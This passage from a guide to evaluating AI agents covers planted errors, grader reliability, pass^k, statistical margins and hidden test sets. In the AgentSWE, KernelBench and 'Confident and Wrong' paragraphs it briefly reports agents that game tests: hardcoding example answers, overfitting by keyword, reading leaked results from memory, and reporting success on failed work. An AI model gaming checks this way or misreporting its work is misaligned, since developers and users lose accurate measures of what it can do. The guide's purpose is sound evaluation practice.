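The gap between the two Who&When benchmarks suggests that planted errors are easier to find, but it doesn't prove this, because the runs come from different systems and some of the human labels may be wrong. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) gives more direct evidence that planting an error can leave a clue.

ALFAgent, a system in Who&When Pro, plays a text game. In one run, the agent says a book is ready to be placed, although an earlier step shows that it hasn't found the book. A grader has to compare the two steps to recognise the error properly. But a simple program that scored the words of each step separately found the step with the planted error in all 311 ALFAgent runs. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3, which read whole runs, found between 56 and 59 percent of these steps. In runs of another system, smolagents, the program found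 95.2 percent of the planted steps from the agent's reasoning alone.

ALFAgent has an even simpler clue. In 310 of the 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning stops right after the planted error, because the resumed run doesn't record any. Two small models that Xu and Gao trained on the labels scored at least 99.7 percent, but lost between 31 and 99 points when plausible reasoning was added to the later steps. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost at most 9. The graders trained on planted errors therefore relied on the clue most, and a developer could deploy such a grader with a nearly perfect test score and little ability to find real mistakes.

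A third benchmark, AFTraj, contains both planted and natural failures. The word-scoring program found 65.7 percent of the planted errors but only 20.0 percent of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1 percent of the planted errors and 54.5 percent of the natural ones, so planted errors aren't easier for every grader. However, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of planting from the effect of the kind of work, because all the coding failures in the test set are planted and most of the natural failures come from other kinds of work.

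The scoring formula can also make a grader look better than it is. In the Aegis data of Kong and colleagues, a run may have several faulty agents. On a measure that gives partial credit, blaming every agent scored 49.2 percent, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0 percent. When Xu and Gao gave credit only for naming the exact set of faulty agents, blaming every agent scored 1.5 percent and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7 percent.

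A grader can find the right step without being able to say what went wrong there. In Deng and colleagues' tests on Who&When Pro, the models that read the whole run at once named the right type of error only 26 to 28 percent of the time. In contrast, *VERSE* (2026), which improves agents' harnesses, replayed recorded runs and found that reading a record identified the kind of failure far more reliably than the step. The result probably depends on how finely the list divides the types of error.

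### Estimating how many errors remain

Planted errors can also help estimate how many natural errors a review has missed. Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed this method for software in the early 1970s. Suppose a tester plants 20 errors in a program, and reviewers who don't know where they are find 15 of them along with 30 natural errors. The reviewers found three quarters of the planted errors. If they also found three quarters of the natural ones, the total number of natural errors is

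30 × 20 / 15 = 40

so about 10 are still in the program. An evaluator could check grades in the same way, by reversing 20 grades known to be correct before a review and counting how many of them the reviewers catch. Afterwards, the evaluator has to restore the reversed grades.

With only 20 planted errors, the estimate is rough. Finding 15 of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate of about 53 to 89 percent, which gives a total of 34 to 56 natural errors.

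A larger problem is the assumption that both kinds of error are equally easy to find. Suppose a grader finds 70 percent of planted errors and 17 percent of natural ones, roughly the rates for the simple method on the two Who&When benchmarks. If there are 100 natural errors, it will find 17, and the formula will give an estimate of

17 / 0.70 ≈ 24

which misses three quarters of them. The estimate can also be too high, since hand-planted bugs were harder to expose than real ones in the 2005 comparison by Andrews and colleagues. Mills's formula is most useful when the evaluator plants copies of errors that earlier reviews really found, and even then the result shouldn't decide a release on its own.

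### A grading routine for a library

For most scenario libraries, a sensible routine has five steps.

1. **Use code wherever it can decide.** Check the final state, including records that should not have changed, and any facts the user needed. Check a step only if the task requires it, such as asking for confirmation before a payment. A tenth of ShellBench's otherwise correct runs failed a safety criterion, so safety needs checks of its own.
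2. **Give the rest to a model judge.** Anthropic recommends using a separate judge for each criterion, allowing the answer "Unknown", and comparing the judge's grades with those of human experts. The judge should see tool results and screenshots as well as the conversation.
3. **Run a reference solution.** It has to pass every check. If there is a second legitimate way to do the task, run that too, since many of the wrong verdicts in OSWorld came from valid solutions that the checker didn't recognise. Then plant an error in the reference solution, such as a refund of the wrong amount, and make sure that it fails.
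4. **Run agents that shouldn't pass.** One does nothing, and another copies everything it can find into its answer. If either passes a task, add a check that separates it from an agent that did the work. For an impossible request, this could be a check that the agent told the customer why it had to refuse.
5. **Have people read a random sample of runs.** Include passes as well as failures, and have two people grade some of the runs separately. Add every run on which the code and the judge disagree, but keep those out of the estimated error rate, because they aren't a random sample. If the readers find no bad run among 60 randomly chosen passes, the share of wrong passes is probably below 5 percent.

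## What carries over from the evaluation of language models

Even an accurate grade is easy to misread if nobody has decided what the scenario measures. Psychologists have worked on this problem since the 1950s, because they have to infer traits such as intelligence and anxiety from test answers. They use the term "construct validity" for how well a test score supports a claim about the underlying trait. Researchers who test language models have adopted this idea and several others that evaluators of agents can also use.

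### Saying what the score measures

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is a review, by a team of 29 experts, of 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks. The review divides each benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. For GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the key. If a model fails because it misreads a problem, its score partly reflects reading ability rather than reasoning.

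Of the 445 articles, 78 percent defined the phenomenon being measured, but nearly half of those definitions covered something without an agreed meaning, such as harmlessness. Only 53 percent of the articles gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks. These shares are approximate, because two experts reading the same article agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

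Agent benchmarks have the same weakness. Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, studied nine benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had used to present a recent model. One had too little documentation to analyse. Of the other eight, only two explicitly named the ability they measure, and seven reported the share of tasks passed. Berndt and colleagues point out that passing such tasks doesn't establish that an agent can design software or review someone else's code, though they don't call any of the benchmarks invalid.

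If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank models in a similar order. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) checked this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks with the same safety label often ranked the models quite differently. Rankings from benchmarks of different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, were often as similar as rankings from benchmarks of the same ability. One benchmark of social bias ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks.

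All 56 benchmarks test single exchanges, so these results don't apply directly to agents. But labels such as "recovers from tool errors" are at least as vague. AgentCheck and RetryRealistic treat working around a denied permission in opposite ways, so they could rank the same agents in opposite orders.

A practical remedy is to split a broad label into parts and score each one. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) separates whether the agent handled the task, whether it followed the policy, and whether it was right to commit to an action. For example, an agent that cancels Mia Li's ticket without her confirmation handles the task but breaks the policy.

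### Changing one thing at a time

In 2020, most language models did one narrow job, such as judging whether a review was positive. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a method for testing such models. The tester lists abilities, such as understanding negation, and tries three kinds of test on each:

- A minimum functionality test is a simple case with an obvious answer.
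- An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the answer.
- A directional test makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one.

One commercial program failed 76.4 percent of simple negations such as "I didn't love the food." Swapping one place name for another changed its verdict in 20.8 percent of cases. When the tester added a negative phrase such as "You are lame", the program rated 34.6 percent of the messages as more positive.

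*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed making small edits to test items that change the right answer. For example, if a caption correctly describes two dogs in a picture, an expert changes "two" to "three" to make the caption false. A model is consistent on such a contrast set only if it gets every version right. Models performed up to 25 percent worse on the edited items than on the originals. Producing 1,000 items took about a week of one person's work.

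Paired clean and faulted runs apply the same principle to agents. Gupta's reworded requests are invariance tests, except that the final state has to stay the same while the wording of the reply can change. The refund scenario with an ambiguous reply is a contrast set, because the refund has gone through in one version and not in the other. An evaluator could make another from Mia Li's request by changing the time she booked from 6 p.m. to 10 a.m. on the same day. She would then have booked 29 hours ago instead of 21, so the agent would have to refuse the cancellation. An agent that always cancels or always refuses would fail one of the two versions.

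It's harder to hold everything else constant for an agent, because one altered response can change every later step. Even AgentCheck's replay covers only the calls that the agent repeats from the clean run. A comparison of final results therefore measures the total effect of the error, including everything the agent did because of it. A developer usually wants to know that total, but it doesn't show which later step made the result worse.

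Gardner and colleagues also note that contrast sets can reveal a weakness but can't rule one out. An agent that handles both versions of Mia Li's request may still misapply the 24-hour rule when the customer is in another time zone.

### Succeeding every time

The measure of consistency that Yao and colleagues introduced with τ-bench is pass^k, the chance that all k runs of a task succeed. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

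pass^k = p^k

and an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time completes eight runs in a row with probability

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. For the same agent and eight runs, it is almost exactly 1. This measure suits a programmer who can try several solutions and keep the one that works, but not a payment agent, whose failed attempts also have consequences.

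An evaluator can't get pass^k for a whole library by raising the average success rate to the power k, because tasks differ in difficulty. The best model in ShellBench passed 62.5 percent of its attempts. If every task had been equally hard, it would have passed all three attempts on 24 percent of tasks and at least one on 95 percent. The actual figures were 48.8 and 75.1 percent, so the model must have passed some tasks nearly always and others almost never. The evaluator therefore has to repeat each task and average the results. With n runs of a task, of which c passed, the estimate is

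pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If five of six runs passed, there are 15 ways to choose four of them, and 5 of those contain only passes, so the estimate of pass^4 is one third.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, applied this measure to questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote new questions based on the kinds of mistakes that people had posted online, and kept a question only if at least one of several models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The final set has 544 questions in 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants.

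The five best of 18 models gave the right answer on 96 to 98 percent of single tries. When Kelly and colleagues required four right answers to each of the four questions in a family, their average score fell to 86 percent. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on whole families.

On average across models, about half of the lost families came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest from questions it got right only some of the time. Repetition alone would have missed many of these losses, since a model can answer three versions of a question correctly every time and always fail the fourth. Evaluators of agents should therefore reword scenarios as well as repeat them.

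The questions come from known weak spots, so the 86 percent doesn't estimate how reliable these models are in everyday use. It also doesn't show that people are more consistent. Individual people, working without a calculator, answered 91 percent of the original questions correctly, but nobody asked them to answer all the variants four times.

Choosing questions that models fail also biases a test toward the quirks of the models used to build it, which is why Gardner and colleagues avoided doing so. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of expert knowledge, warns that a question that merely stumps models isn't necessarily a good one. Selecting for failure also picks up faulty questions, since models tend to "fail" those too. In 251 of the question families that Kelly and colleagues wrote, at least three of four people had solved the original question, but a later audit removed 115 of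 these families for ambiguity, wrong answers or unfaithful variants. A team that builds scenarios from its agent's failures should expect to discard many of those scenarios.

An agent can also be consistently wrong. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) studies coding agents that fail in the same way each time and report success. A majority vote over several runs doesn't help with such an agent.

### Error bars, pairs and clusters

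Only 16 percent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used error bars or statistical tests to compare results. AgentCheck, whose best agent passed 105 of 120 scenarios while a Gemini agent passed 96, shows why they matter. The gap is 7.5 percentage points. If two separate sets of 120 scenarios had produced these scores, the 95 percent margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.875 × 0.125 / 120 + 0.800 × 0.200 / 120) ≈ 0.093

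or about 9 points, so the gap could easily be chance.

But both agents attempted the same scenarios, and a comparison scenario by scenario usually gives a smaller margin. A scenario that both agents pass, or both fail, says nothing about which is better. Only the disagreements count. If b is the number of scenarios that only the first agent passed, c the number that only the second passed, and n the total, the margin is

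1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Here b − c must be 9. The scores that Mazumder and Lia report for each type of error are consistent with anywhere from 11 disagreements (10 to 1) to 39 (24 to 15). With 11, the margin of error is about 5 points and the first agent is clearly better on these scenarios. With 39, it is about 10 points and the comparison is inconclusive. The totals are the same in both cases, which is a good reason to publish the result of every scenario, as *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends. Mazumder and Lia have made their scored trajectories public, so anyone can count the disagreements.

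*Singularity-Bench* (2026) compares models by counting the tasks on which each did better. After training with a recipe written by experts, a small model solved 37 tasks that it had failed before and failed 12 that it had solved. If training made no difference, each of these 49 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split this uneven would occur about once in 2,000 times. A model trained by Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the expert-trained one on 18 tasks and worse on 18, which is no evidence of a difference.

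Related scenarios provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. If an agent believes an outdated share price, it will probably also believe an outdated exchange rate, so the second scenario adds little. For groups of m scenarios whose results have a correlation of ρ within a group, the equivalent number of independent scenarios is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

In Humanity's First Exam, the correlation within families of questions was between 0.09 and 0.20 for the 12 best models. At 0.20, the 544 questions give about as much information as 340 independent ones. Kelly and colleagues account for this by resampling whole families, not single questions, when they calculate error bars.

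AgentCheck's scenarios also come in related groups, one for each of twelve error types, and the first agent's lead comes from only three of them. It passed four more scenarios than the Gemini agent on irrelevant answers, four more on empty results and two more on contradictory tools. It passed one fewer on permission denials, and the two agents tied on the other eight types. If the twelve types are a sample of all the errors that tools might produce, there are effectively only twelve comparisons, and the margin of error grows to about 10.5 points. A company that cares only about these twelve types doesn't need this correction.

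### Keeping some tests hidden

A developer who keeps adjusting an agent until it passes a set of scenarios may only be fitting it to those scenarios. In October 2026, *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured this with coding agents that build other agents. In ten of the 25 tasks, the coding agent starts from scratch with a written requirement, such as an agent that translates scientific PDFs, and two example cases. It can test its work on the examples as it goes. The software then freezes the finished agent and runs it on six hidden cases.

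Eleven of these builds ended with a score of at least 90 out of 100 on the examples, but the agents they produced averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. One of these agents had the answers to its two examples written into its code.

Overfitting explains only part of that gap. The hidden cases also test parts of the requirement that the examples leave out, so a builder could fail them by implementing only part of the requirement. Selecting the runs with the best example scores also favours lucky runs. In another five tasks, the builder improves an agent that already works. These tasks give a cleaner comparison because their visible and hidden cases come from the same pool. The average gain was 13.1 points on visible cases and 1.8 on hidden ones. The worst result came from a builder based on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which sorted tasks by keyword and gave its agent instructions for each category it had seen.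 The agent gained 59.4 points on the visible cases and lost 15.1 on the hidden ones.

Developers need some scenarios to work with and others that they never see. Wang and colleagues repeated two tasks with different numbers of examples. On the hidden cases, builders with no examples averaged 0 and 4.2 on the two tasks, while builders with two examples averaged 34.3 and 33.5. *SWE-bench Science* (2026) keeps its private tests outside the agent's workspace and reports public and private scores side by side, which makes any gap visible.

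A maintainer who splits a library into public and hidden parts should keep each family of related scenarios together. If one version of Mia Li's request is public and a reworded version is hidden, a developer who has tuned the agent on the first has nearly seen the second. Kelly and colleagues published 28 complete families and kept the other 108 private. The maintainer should also use the hidden part sparingly, perhaps only before a release. Each time developers change the agent in response to a score on the hidden part, they learn a little about its scenarios.

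Scenarios can also leak into a model's training data. Bean and colleagues recommend adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets people search training data for the benchmark. They also recommend testing models on new questions of the same kind. Models did much worse on new problems similar to GSM8K's, which suggests they had seen the originals or close copies.

Agents can also find answers during the test. KernelBench, a benchmark of code for graphics processors, left correct results in the processor's memory, and Zhu and colleagues report that an agent's program could read them.

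### When to retire a scenario

A scenario is saturated once every agent passes it. Anthropic warns that as a test approaches saturation, large improvements in ability produce only small increases in score. The code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's short coding tests didn't capture the model's gains on longer tasks.

Before retiring a saturated scenario, the maintainer should run it repeatedly and with different wording. A model that succeeds on 98 percent of single attempts can still have room to improve when it has to succeed every time. If the agent passes these runs too, the scenario can join the regression tests and run less often. Scenarios from serious incidents are worth keeping there permanently, because a new version of an agent can bring back an old mistake.

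A leaked scenario can still serve as a public example, but its score should no longer count in comparisons. The maintainer should remove scenarios from the active library if they test a discontinued feature or a rule the company has changed. Whenever scenarios are removed, the maintainer should run the same agent once on the old and new versions of the library and publish both scores.

### What is different about agents

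Language models that answer the same exam question all read the same text, but agents in the same scenario may read quite different things because each decides what to look up. This is why the timing of counterevidence matters. RITE restores equal conditions by starting every agent from the same half-finished record, but this leaves out the choices that led to that record.

Agent environments also break more often. Of the 5,823 failed answers in Humanity's First Exam, only 5 came from errors in the testing software, while Dong and colleagues traced 7 of 150 failed agent runs to broken tasks. Such problems can affect many runs at once. Anthropic notes that if a server runs out of memory during ten runs, the failures aren't independent. A formula that treats them as ten separate results will give an error bar that is too small. Zhu and colleagues recommend that the software detect interruptions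 in outside services and stop the evaluation.

The harness can also affect a score as much as the model does. On the PDF task in AgentSWE, GPT-5.5 scored 21.8 in one harness and 42.8 in another. But each figure comes from a single build, and scores vary widely between builds. On a different task, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 in three attempts with the same harness. A fair comparison of harnesses needs several builds with each.

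Running every task several times is expensive. In *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), which has 200 tasks about finding bugs in interactive software, two agents passed nearly the same share of tasks, but one took an average of 12 minutes per task and the other took 102. For the slower agent, one pass through the benchmark takes 340 hours, and eight passes take 2,720. Running tasks in parallel gives results sooner but doesn't lower the cost.

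An evaluator with a fixed number of runs therefore has to choose between more scenarios and more repeats. Suppose an agent's success rate averages 80 percent and varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 30 points. If 240 runs are spread over 240 scenarios, the standard error of the average is 2.6 points. Running 30 scenarios eight times each raises it to 5.7 points, but only the repeats show how often the agent succeeds eight times in a row. A reasonable compromise is to run most scenarios once and repeat those where an occasional failure would be serious, such as payments.

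### Planted errors as a check on any grader

Planting an error in a correct solution to test the grader is a method from agent evaluation that works just as well for ordinary questions and answers. In Humanity's First Exam, the grader is a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model from another company rechecked the answers marked wrong and judged only 3 percent of them to be possibly right or defensible. That check can find good answers that the grader rejected, but not bad answers that it accepted.

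To find those, a tester could take correct answers, change one detail in each and submit them again. The best changes would resemble the models' real mistakes. In 40 percent of failures, the model's answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. For the question about the mugs without steam, where the right answer is four, the tester could submit "five" and "four or five" and see whether the grader accepts either.
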